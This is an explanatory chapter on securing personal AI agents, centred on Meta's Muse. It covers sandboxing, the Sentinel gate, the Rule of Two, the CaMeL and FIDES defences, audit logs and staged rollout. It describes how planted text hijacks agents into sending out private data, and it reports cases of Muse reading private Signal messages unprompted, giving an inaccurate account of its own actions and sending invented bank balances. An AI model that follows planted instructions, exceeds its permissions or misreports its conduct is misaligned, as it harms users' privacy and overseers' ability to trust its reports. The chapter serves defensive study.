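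The division lets Muse do almost anything inside its cell. Muse can have administrator rights there so that it can install programs and write its own tools. On the rest of the machine, Linux treats it as an ordinary account with no special powers. If planted text led Muse to run the most destructive commands available, they could ruin the cell but shouldn't be able to switch off the Sentinel or open the password store.

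Meta also removes some of the privileges that administrators normally have, including those for inspecting other running programs and reconfiguring the network. Removing the network privilege should make it harder for a hijacked agent to route its traffic around the Sentinel.

Another service outside the cell uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to detect prompt injection. These models and classifiers can misjudge what they inspect, so the service's reliability can only be expressed as a measured rate. The table lists the controls that enforce more definite limits.

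| Control | Property enforced | Components that must work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine for each user | One user's agent can't reach another user's machine | The virtualization software and Meta's cloud network | The agent damages or leaks what is on its own machine |
| Runtime cell | The agent can't alter the security services or read their data | The Linux kernel and the cell's settings | The agent misuses the tools it has |
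| Hidden credentials | Real passwords never appear in the text the model receives | The password store and the program that enters passwords | The agent does something harmful after logging in |
| One-time card from Link | The shop never receives the user's real card number | Link and the card network | The agent buys the wrong thing |
| Sentinel | No request reaches the internet without passing the Sentinel | The Sentinel's software and the network settings that send all traffic to it | The Sentinel approves a harmful request |

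Some of the harms in the last column can be remedied afterwards. Meta announced that Link's purchase protections cover what Muse buys, with free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. That would help someone whose agent ordered the wrong keyboard, if the purchase was eligible.

The virtual machine's isolation protects a user from other people's agents, but it doesn't keep all her data on one machine. The virtual machine sends out limited data to run the model and to report on how the system is working.

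### When a trusted component fails

Koebler reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) that, in the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers had found several serious flaws in components that Muse's isolation depends on. Some were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. According to a source at Meta, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. The problem was serious enough to come to Mark Zuckerberg's attention.

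Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the repair work began on 27 August, 12 days before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after people had begun connecting their email. The anonymous source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what many engineers think. The executives' post is better evidence of the flaws, because they mentioned "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the Linux virtualization software).

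Koebler notes that a burst of security work before a big launch isn't unusual. Finding flaws before release is also better than finding them afterwards. As part of its response, Meta reduced the number of its own systems that Muse agents could reach and restricted the network destinations available to the machines hosting them. These limits are sensible whatever other flaws remain, because an agent that escaped could reach less.

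Meta's bug bounty reflects the importance of this boundary. Its highest reward, for an escape from the virtual machine, is more than twice the maximum for a prompt injection that affects one user, for example by emptying their inbox. An escape could expose many users and Meta itself.

An attacker can also bypass the isolated machine. In September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who founded the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already running on a Mac take control of the owner's agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to obtain the location of a linked iPhone. The flaw was in the app, outside the virtual machine, and the attacker's commands would appear to come from the owner, so the isolation could work perfectly and still not prevent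 the attack.

Malware on a Mac can do a lot of harm without an agent, but here it needed no special permission from the operating system, and the agent let it reach a phone too. Meta fixed the app within a day.

Data can also leave through an approved channel. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to collect all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. It sent 6.8 GB (after unpacking), apparently the whole file system of his agent's Linux environment. The archive included internal documentation, the agent's memory and logs, and some keys of the kind programs use to log in to other computers. James did not establish whether the keys worked or demonstrate an escape from the environment.

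James was the owner and had asked for the files, so nobody else's agent reached his machine and Meta's promise of isolation held. But every interaction with the outside world is supposed to go through the Sentinel, which presumably allowed the transfer. Outsiders can't tell from this case whether it would have blocked the same transfer if planted text had caused it, or if the destination had been a stranger's account. The case does show that checking data before it leaves the machine is a much weaker guarantee than keeping it there.

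Anthropic had a related problem with its own agents. According to Willison, the risks it had missed included a way for data to leave through one of Anthropic's own services. Designers tend to list their own company's services as safe destinations, but an attacker may be able to use them too.

### Google's limits on Android

Google makes both the Gemini assistant and the Android operating system, so it can build some of the agent's limits into Android. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promises that Gemini can access only the apps in which the user allows it to work, and not the rest of the device. Android enforces this limit, so it depends mainly on Android working correctly. If the user hasn't allowed the photo app, Gemini can't open it, even if the model has been deceived.

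Google's promise about money is less definite. Gemini "is designed to require" confirmation before a purchase. That wording could mean that the operating system enforces the confirmation or that the model has only learned to ask for it. Google also promises that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to. While Gemini works in an app, the user can watch it or see a notification that they can't dismiss.

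Muse has a whole computer, with a control on what leaves it, while Gemini on Android is limited to a list of apps. The list is easier to understand, and enforcing it requires no judgement about individual requests. But it is coarse, because a user who allows a messaging app gives Gemini access to private chats, text from strangers and the send button all at once. Muse's email connection offers finer control, because the user can let Muse read email without letting it send any.

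Google writes that it is still building protections against prompt injection for Gemini's actions on Android. It wants other companies to adopt its practices as a standard, but the limits it describes are for its own assistant. Another company's agent reaches the phone through the permissions that Android offers to apps in general.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A designer can also decide which abilities an agent should never have at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that makes the agent send out the user's data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, but planted text may still spoil the work of an agent that reads untrusted content.

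Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this idea into a design rule almost a year before Muse launched. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

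C covers more than Willison's external communication because it includes any "change state" action, such as deleting a file. An attacker who makes an agent delete a person's photos has done serious harm without receiving anything. If a task needs all of A, B and C in one session, the agent must not work autonomously, and its actions need a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

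The rule gives the following results for some everyday tasks.

| Task | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new email, with no way to send anything or open links | Yes | Yes | No | Satisfies the rule |
| Compare washing machines online, in a browser with no logins or personal data | Yes | No | Yes | Satisfies the rule |
| Email a spouse the month's total from the user's own budget spreadsheet | No | Yes | Yes | Satisfies the rule |
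| Move the user's appointments to new times the user has typed in | No | Yes | Yes | Satisfies the rule, if the agent doesn't read other people's invitations |
| Delete unwanted newsletters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the rule |
| Negotiate with strangers over a bicycle and arrange a pick-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the rule |
| Find a hotel online and book it with a saved card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the rule |

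Many of the tasks people want a personal agent for break the rule. An agent can still do them, but it needs supervision. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and has the user's private information. It satisfies the rule if a person confirms every reservation and payment and the assistant visits only web addresses from trusted sources. It may not construct addresses itself and visit them, because they could leak private data.

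Splitting a task can reduce the need for supervision. In the hotel example, one session could search the web without any personal data and produce a short list. The user would then pick a hotel, and a new session would book it without reading any more reviews. Meta also describes changing what an agent can do within a session. For example, an agent could use the internet first, then have its communications permanently cut off before it opens private systems.

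Starting a new session helps only if the agent's memory doesn't carry planted text into it. To apply the rule strictly, a designer has to label notes that contain text written by strangers or keep those notes out of later sessions.

When an agent lacks C, the rule guarantees that planted text can't make it send or change anything. The trusted components are the software that switches tools off, the software that separates sessions, and the filter that decides which sources are trustworthy. The filter is probably the weakest. Meta suggests that an email agent with B and C could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, but an attacker can take over a friend's account.

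Meta also warns that the rule isn't enough to prevent mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with only B and C can delete the wrong files even when nobody is attacking it, and a user can still confirm a dangerous action without reading the warning.

Muse can have all three properties at once, so it needs supervision under Meta's rule. In 2025 Meta preferred ordinary software restrictions and human approval, but expected these to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It planned to research "oversight agents" that could supervise instead, and the Sentinel looks like the result. The Sentinel is a reliable means of validation only if its error rate is low enough, and Meta hasn't published that rate. When Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace replies, he stopped approving them himself and left the Sentinel as the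 only supervisor of a task with all three properties.

### Designs that track where data came from

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as trustworthy or not. A more precise design tracks each piece of data, so an agent can read a stranger's message and still use private data, as long as the two don't mix in a dangerous way. The best-known example is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

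Suppose a man tells his agent, "Send my tax summary to my accountant. His address is in his last email." An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, so planted text in the email could change its plan. CaMeL uses two models instead. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the plan has four steps:

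1. Find the accountant's latest email.
2. Extract the address from it.
3. Fetch the tax summary.
4. Send the summary to that address.

A second, "quarantined" model, which can't call any tools, reads the email and extracts the address. If the email contains an instruction to forward bank statements as well, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the email. *CaMeLoT* credits this separation to an earlier pattern of Willison's.

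Planted text could still cause the second model to extract a thief's address, and the agent would then send the man's tax summary there while following the plan exactly. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, checks these records against a policy before each tool call. If the tax summary's record lists only the man and his accountant's known address as permitted readers, the interpreter refuses to send the file to the address from the email.

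CaMeL prevents text from untrusted sources from adding or reordering steps in the plan, and it prevents any value from going to a tool in a way that the policy forbids. This protection depends on the interpreter, the records and the policy. Neither model has to resist the attack, but the planning model still has to write a sensible plan, and the policy has to be right. If the policy lets anyone read the tax summary, CaMeL will send the file to the thief.

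According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, one of the tests that Meta used on Muse Spark. CaMeL can also protect several cooperating agents, which is relevant to products like Muse that can start many smaller agents for one job. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which one agent queries a database and another coordinates the work. Each receives the planted text as the output of a tool, so CaMeL keeps the text from changing what either agent does next.

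CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. In the 2025 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

That average may understate the loss for a personal agent, because the loss depends on the task. For example, an agent using CaMeL to sell a bicycle could have the quarantined model extract a number from each buyer's message, and its plan could then accept the offer if the number is at least $300. A dishonest buyer could influence only the number, and the agent could verify the payment before handing anything over. But the plan would also need a step for answering a buyer who asks whether the bike fits someone 190 cm tall. CaMeL works less well when the next step depends heavily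 on what a stranger writes, because the agent can't plan as much beforehand.

FIDES, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2025, lets the model choose its next step as it goes, but labels data by how confidential it is and how far the system can trust its source. If the model reads a stranger's email, whatever it produces next inherits a low-trust label, and a policy can prevent low-trust steps from making payments. These inherited labels would soon block most useful actions, so FIDES can store the email without showing it to the planning model. A separate model can then answer a narrow question about the email, such as whether it mentions Saturday.

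FIDES blocks actions reserved for trusted data when untrusted data has influenced them, and it stops confidential data from going to recipients the policy rules out. These protections hold only if the labels, the policy and the tracking code are all correct. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, selectively hiding data increased the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

Someone still has to write policies for both systems, and that may be the hardest part in a consumer product. A family can't list everyone who may learn that it will be away next weekend as easily as a bank can specify who may receive an account statement, and the family's list changes when a neighbour offers to water the plants.

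### How Muse read Signal messages

Paul (2026) reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that Muse had unexpectedly reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default.

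Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, it did so using permissions it had received during setup, without Meta's Connector tool, where users choose which apps to link. On Android, these permissions gave it access to notifications. On the laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility features for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

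Muse got the text of Signal messages without breaking the app's encryption. A phone has to show a message to its recipient in readable form, and a program with permission to see notifications may see the text there. The testers asked Muse for the messages, whereas the employee received her reminder unprompted. The tests therefore show that Muse could get the text, but not how often it does so without being asked.

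Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) also reports Meta's explanation that notification access is a standard Android option that users must opt in to, and that Mac users must click "allow" for accessibility and screen recording, then confirm again in the settings. Meta also says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

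The different versions might explain why the employee's colleague found notification access on by default, but they don't refute the outside tests. Meta's point about opting in doesn't really answer the complaint. A person who wants delivery reminders can let Muse see notifications during setup without realising that she has also let it read her sister's messages. The list of connected apps makes this misunderstanding more likely, since someone who hasn't connected Signal has good reason to think that Muse can't see it.

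Android enforced the permission as written by letting an app with access to notifications read them, so no control had failed. The Sentinel may have had nothing to stop either, because Muse relayed the message to its owner and not to a stranger. A gate can check whether a permission covers an action, but it has no record of what the user intended when she gave the permission. It also can't establish whether a permitted action is a good idea unless someone has built that judgement into it. Another user might have given the same permission and been grateful for the reminder.

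Muse could narrow this gap by requesting notifications only from selected apps, or by warning users during setup that it will see the text of private messages. It could also treat any app the user has not connected as off limits, even if the device allows access, so that the Connector list works the way most people probably think it does.

Apple changed its operating system in the same week as the Reuters report. An *Inc.* magazine columnist had accused Muse of reading private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple said the update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions aimed at agents. The operating system is a sensible place for the fix. Apple created the accessibility permission for people who need help using a computer, and users can choose better if the system asks about AI agents separately. The operating system can also enforce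 the answer for every company's agent, not only Meta's, but users still have to understand the new question.

*Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Signal would block screenshots of messages by default on Apple's and Google's systems, mainly because of the agents those companies are building into them. This protects messages without relying on an agent to behave well, but it stops people from taking ordinary screenshots unless they change a setting.

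Other companies have refused agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts and act for them, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. If the bank can recognise agents, its refusal holds whatever the customer has allowed on her phone, but it also stops her agent from paying a bill she wants paid.

Signal's users can turn off the app's screenshot block, but doing so also affects the people they message. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, warned that once an agent captures a conversation, the privacy of everyone in it is at risk. A permission on the recipient's device may be enough for an agent to read messages from someone who has never used an agent.

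## Audit logs

The employee whose agent reminded her about her sister's Signal message had good reason to ask how it got the text. Nobody can answer that reliably unless a program recorded what happened at the time. This record of actions, times and permissions is the audit log. Ordinary software, separate from the model, should write it while the agent works.

A chat history differs from an audit log because it records what the user and the agent wrote to each other. If the agent writes "I've ordered your kettle", the history includes that sentence even if no shop received an order. Live monitoring checks actions as they happen and can stop them, but it doesn't have to keep a record. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists audit logs and live monitoring separately among the practices open to companies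 that deploy agents, and recommends audit logs "where appropriate". They are surely appropriate for an agent that spends its owner's money.

### Asking the agent what happened

Most users will ask the agent what it did. Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist who accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac, asked Muse, and it answered that it had read the text in notification banners. InternetUA's *Заплутався і прочитав* (2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta rejected this explanation and said Muse had become confused about its own actions. According to Meta, Muse could not read the Messages app unless the user had turned on both a dedicated connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS setting. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off.

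Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's claim. Reece, who develops a Mac app, added code to it that tried to open the Messages database, and macOS refused. When Reece tried going through another program that might have had access, macOS showed a prompt, which Aten would have noticed. So Muse probably didn't open the database without permission. But it may not have needed the database, since in the later Reuters tests it read Signal messages with the help of screenshots. Reece thought it "really hard to go back in time" and establish what had gone wrong. A log entry naming the source of the text would have made that much easier.

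When a user asks a model why it did something, the model produces new text, and the user can't tell from reading it whether it is a memory or a plausible guess. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes it better evidence than a later explanation. But that reasoning is still the model's output and may leave out whatever actually led to the action.

### What an entry needs

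A later reader should be able to reconstruct an action without relying on anybody's recollection. That takes six things, in one entry or in several linked ones:

- the request that started the task, in the user's own words
- the data the agent read, and where each piece came from
- the tool call, with details such as the amount and the recipient
- the permission the action relied on, and when the user gave it
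- the result, taken from the outside service and not from the model's summary
- the version of the model and of the software around it

Without the data the agent read, nobody can tell whether the agent misread a web page or the page was false, but developers will be tempted to leave this data out of the log because it is bulky and private. The permission determined the outcome of Meta's review of the keyboard sale. The version matters because Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and a fault may exist in only one of them.

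Here is an invented log for one purchase. The software also stamps each entry with the date and the model version.

| Entry | Time | What happened | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:02:10 | The owner writes: "Order a blue kettle for under $60 that arrives by Friday" | The owner's message | New task |
| 2 | 19:02:14 | The agent reads product pages at three shops | Standing permission to browse | Copies of the three pages |
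| 3 | 19:03:40 | The agent reads the delivery address in its memory | Standing permission to use saved addresses | Note dated 12 May |
| 4 | 19:04:02 | The model requests a payment of $54.90 to the second shop | None yet | The gate refers the payment to the owner |
| 5 | 19:06:31 | The owner presses "allow" on a prompt with the item, price, shop and address | Approval for this purchase only | The gate releases the payment |
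| 6 | 19:06:33 | The payment service charges a one-time card $54.90 | Entry 5 | The shop's order number, delivery on Thursday |

If a red kettle arrives by mistake, the page copies from entry 2 show whether the shop listed the wrong colour or the model misread the listing. If the parcel goes to the owner's old flat, entry 3 traces the address to a note from May that nobody updated. If she says she never agreed to the purchase, entry 5 gives the time and contents of the prompt, but it can't establish whether she read it or whether her son was holding the phone.

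### Why tamper-evident doesn't mean complete

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly change it. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, a guide to software that coordinates AI agents, describes a common protection. The software adds a code to each entry, which it calculates from the entry's text, the previous entry's code and a secret key:

code₄ = HMAC(key, entry₄ + code₃)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a key into a short code. Any change in the text produces a different code, and nobody can calculate the right one without the key. If an intruder changes $54.90 to $34.90 in entry 4, the entry no longer matches its code. Because code₅ depends on code₄, and code₆ on code₅, a check that recalculates the chain will fail from entry 4 onwards. The guide advises operators to run this check on a schedule and to store the key away from the log, since an intruder who found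 both could forge the whole chain.

This method reveals only changes to existing entries. If the agent bought a second kettle by a route that the recording software doesn't cover, the chain would still be intact. An entry that was false when the software wrote it still has a valid code. If someone deletes entries 5 and 6, the shorter chain also passes the check, unless another system has kept a copy of the latest code. A company that holds both the log and the key can rewrite everything, though it could reassure outsiders by regularly sending the latest code to someone it doesn't control.

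A log is complete only if every action passes through the software that records it and the agent cannot switch that software off. A gate needs the same conditions, so it is a natural place to keep a log. Muse's Sentinel looks well suited to this. In WIRED's launch story, which Fast Feed reproduces, Singleton explains that the Sentinel matches actions to existing permissions and that its prompts go to the user without passing through the model. The Sentinel therefore has access to the action, the permission and the user's answer without relying on the model for them.

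However, the Sentinel controls what leaves the machine, and an agent can read a saved note or file without sending anything, so other software has to record those reads. When James asked Muse for its files, the archive it sent included logs, so the agent had access to at least some of them. If it has administrator rights where the logs are stored, planted text might lead it to alter them. The logs could still help an engineer find a bug, but an investigator would want a copy from outside the agent's part of the machine.

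### What products let users see

At launch, Meta promised that Muse would show people "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". A single unrecorded action would break that promise, and the agent's plans can change as soon as it reads another page. The launch statement doesn't specify whether the trail includes the data Muse read, the permission it relied on or the model version, and a trail could list every action without recording any of these.

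Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in their index provided detailed traces of their actions, along with the model's reasoning. Six more showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls, which is closer to the agent's own account than to a log. For 12 of the 30, they found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached their usage limit, which doesn't show what the agent did.

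These counts cover what users could see at the end of 2025. For many of the business products, it was unclear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. A developer may keep much fuller records than it shows, but records that users can't see are little help to them in disputing a charge.

### Signed requests

Shops, banks and mail providers keep their own records, which can be used to check the agent's log. If a shop recorded two orders from the agent and the log shows only one, the log is incomplete. But this comparison works only if the shop can tell which visits came from the agent, and many agents look like ordinary customers.

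A browser sends each website a short label identifying itself. Anyone can copy this label, so a site also needs to know which internet addresses the real agent uses. Developers had published both a stable label and the addresses for only seven of the 30 agents in the index. Six agents used labels resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them hard to distinguish from a person.

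ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. The developer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software uses the secret key to add a digital signature to each request, and the website checks the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid, the request came from ChatGPT Agent, unless someone has stolen the secret key. The signature is an enforced property, but it only identifies the agent. By itself, it doesn't prove that the user wanted what the agent requested.

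According to Forkast, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have competing schemes for purchases by agents, and Mastercard calls its scheme "Verifiable Intent". The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, set up a working group on agent authentication in April 2026.

Developers have a reason not to sign their agents' requests, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it, and agents that identify themselves honestly may be blocked first. Amazon, which also blocks Muse, threatened legal action against Perplexity because the Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Voluntary signing will probably remain unusual unless websites treat identified agents better than disguised ones.

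### The bank balances

In November 2026, a Meta employee was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it also told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared the data was someone else's. Paul, who reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse's unwanted actions, reports that other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One employee described a conversation about picking up a coffee table as a "possible cross-account context leak".

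Meta answered that the model had made things up. Ma reports a fuller explanation from a member of Meta's superintelligence team, who blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. He wrote that the inventions tended towards uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and that some users had received updates on their Bitcoin balances. This explanation is plausible, because a model that has to open a conversation with news may well invent some if it has none.

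The evidence is less settled than Meta's answer suggests. Ma writes that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul quotes a spokesperson who said this only of "many" of them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or real. A leak was also plausible, since Koebler had reported serious flaws in Muse's isolation shortly before launch. Those flaws don't show that anything leaked in November, but they are a reason to want records.

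At least three explanations fit what the employee saw. The model may have invented the balances. Another person's balances may have got into the model's input, for example through a mixed-up memory store. Or the model may have written the message for another user, and Meta's servers delivered it to the wrong one. The last is possible because, according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), the model runs on shared systems outside the user's virtual machine.

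Each explanation would leave different traces, if the software kept them.

| Record | Invented | Leaked into the model's text | Delivered to the wrong user | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text the model received for the employee's chat | No balances | Both balances | No balances | The employee's virtual machine, perhaps also Meta's model servers |
| The reply the model produced to that text | Contains the balances | Contains the balances | A different reply | Meta's model servers |
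| The record of which reply went to which machine | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Meta |
| What other users' agents had read | Probably no match | A match | Probably a match | Other users' virtual machines |

The employee could at most check the first row himself. If he found no balances there, he would have ruled out one kind of leak, but he still couldn't tell an invention from a misdelivered message. Finding the balances wouldn't prove a leak either, because they might come from a spam email in his own inbox. A log should therefore record the source of everything the agent reads. Even a complete audit trail of one user's agent may not settle a question about two users.

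Meta is in a much better position to check what happened. Sheasha calls the user's virtual machine the "system of record", but the text that the model processes has to leave it. Axios reported that Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out, so Meta probably keeps at least some of the text it would need. It may have checked these records before it answered, but it seems not to have published what it found. A short technical account of one message would have been far more convincing than the word "hallucination".

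The banks could also help, but a single matching balance would prove very little. There are a million possible balances below $10,000, counting cents, so a bank with many millions of customers may well have several with exactly $2,722.58. One person who had both balances on the same day would be strong evidence of a leak, but each bank knows only the balance held there.

### A Muse that Meta can't look inside

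Searching other users' data for two bank balances would itself be an intrusion. Singleton told WIRED that, in the current version, Meta's rules bar the company from looking at users' Muse data, but that access would still be technically possible.

Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version that Meta planned for later in 2026, would change this. Each virtual machine would run in a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to hide a program's data even from the company operating the computer. The encryption key would stay on the user's devices. Meta is developing the system with Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, and apparently had not released it by early December.

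Users could verify part of the arrangement. Before a device sends anything, it can check which software the server is running, a step called attestation. Meta plans to publish the software in machine-readable form, keep a public log of versions and let selected security firms inspect the source code. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes similar requirements for an earlier product, in which an attempt to weaken confidentiality must either make the system shut down safely or become publicly discoverable.

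NCC Group (2025), a security company that audited WhatsApp's message summaries, found no way in the source code to use the data for other purposes. But it noted that the guarantees depend mainly on hardware from AMD and NVIDIA with "imperfect track records". Attestation lets a device verify that it is connected to the published software, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that this can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors.

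The public log lists versions of the software but does not record what any agent did, so it isn't an audit log. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* describes an earlier confidential product from Meta that has such a log for its software but keeps no lasting record of messages. A personal agent needs some lasting records because it has to remember things and continue tasks for days. The confidential Muse could keep a full audit log on the user's own machine, but Meta couldn't read it.

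An investigator, whatever their legal powers, would then depend on the user's log and the records of outside services. The user could unlock the log and hand it over, which works well when the user is the victim. It works badly when the agent has harmed someone else, because that person has no key and the owner may prefer to keep quiet or may have lost the device. Outside services would have their own records of orders, payments and emails. These can show that a message arrived, but not whether the owner wrote it, the model sent it by mistake, or text planted by a stranger caused the model to send it.

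Detecting faults across users would also become harder, because Meta's engineers could no longer compare similar failures directly. They would need reports from users, or software inside each machine that shares only totals, such as the number of actions the Sentinel blocked that day. A total could reveal a sudden jump after an update, but it would not help them trace two bank balances. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on confidential computing at OpenAI, argues that it can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data, but counts incidents, appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems.

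Encryption might have prevented the bank problem. If the servers encrypted each reply for one particular user, nobody else could read it if it were misdelivered. Encryption would not prevent invented balances, though, and a worried user would have even less chance of getting Meta to find out whether the balances were invented or another user's. For most people that may be a good tradeoff, provided they can export their own log in a form that an outside expert can read.

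### Who reads the log

The agent's owner is the person most likely to read its log, usually only after something has gone wrong. A good log lets her fix the problem much faster, because it gives her the order number for a return or lists the emails the agent deleted while she can still restore them. The log also matters for blame, perhaps more than users expect. Paul reports that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, and a user without a record of what she approved will find it hard to argue that the agent did something she hadn't approved.

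Learning from failures requires reading many logs, and no company can do that by hand. If 2.5 million people use an agent on a given day and each agent takes ten actions, the logs gain 25 million entries. A person who spent five seconds on each entry could read 5,760 in eight hours, so the company would need more than 4,300 readers every day, all of them looking at other people's private business. Software therefore has to do most of the reading. It can find entries that break a known rule or look unusual, but the Marketplace reply that sent a buyer to Robb's home would have looked like thousands of others.

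Companies can still use complaints to find which log entries to read. Meta learned of the two balances because a man who had asked about the tides noticed them and wrote a post. If the message had gone to someone who did bank with Capital One but didn't remember their exact balance, they might never have asked where the figure came from.

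## Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product in steps and can stop or reverse the release between them. An AI agent might go to 1,000 people in the first month, 100,000 in the second and everyone after that. The main reason for doing this is that complaints are most useful while few people have the product, because the company can still fix a fault before it affects everyone else.

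Several other kinds of limited release resemble a staged rollout. In internal testing, a company's own employees use the product before the public does. A waiting list controls how fast people join, often because the company is short of servers. It becomes a staged rollout only if someone checks the results before admitting the next group. A regional launch opens the product to one country at a time, usually for reasons of law, language or marketing. The first stage of a regional launch can be large, since starting in the US opens the product to more than 200 million adults on the first day.

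### From websites to GPT-2

Internet companies have released software updates in stages for years. They send a new version to perhaps 1% of users, compare those users' crashes and complaints with everyone else's, and widen the release if nothing looks wrong. Engineers call this a canary release.

OpenAI applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, in 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version in February and larger ones in May, August and November, and studied the effects between releases. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions released before the last one, but it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had also reproduced it.

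The stages of GPT-2's release differed in model size, not in number of users. OpenAI also couldn't recall a model once people had downloaded it. Muse and Dots run on their companies' own servers, so Meta or OpenAI can withdraw a faulty version.

### What makes a stage informative

A company learns very little from a slow release unless it has decided which harms to look for. A useful stage needs a stopping rule set in advance, measurements that would detect those harms, and a way to reverse the release.

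A stopping rule might pause the release if the agent emails the wrong person more than twice among the first 100,000 users. Without such a rule, managers have to interpret a worrying number after the advertising has started, and they can usually find a reason to continue.

The measurements used in a staged rollout have to be able to detect the harm in question. If an agent that sells users' old furniture gives out phone numbers too freely, crash counts won't reveal it. User ratings may not either, because users may be happy with how quickly the furniture sells.

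To reverse a rollout, the company needs a previous version that still works and a way to switch to it quickly. For an agent, the company should also have some means of repairing what the faulty version did, such as restoring deleted emails.

### How many clean actions are enough?

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent. The chance that it completes n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

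(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A record of n actions without a failure supports a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test control software that learns by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5%.

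A company therefore needs about 3 million actions without a failure to support a claim of "under one in a million". The table assumes ten actions per person per day. Its last column gives the expected number of failures if the true failure rate is ten times the rate the company hopes for.

| People with the agent | Actions per day | Time to reach 3 million actions | Failures per day at a true rate of one in 100,000 |
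|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 days | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 30 days | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 3 days | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 43 minutes | 1,000 |

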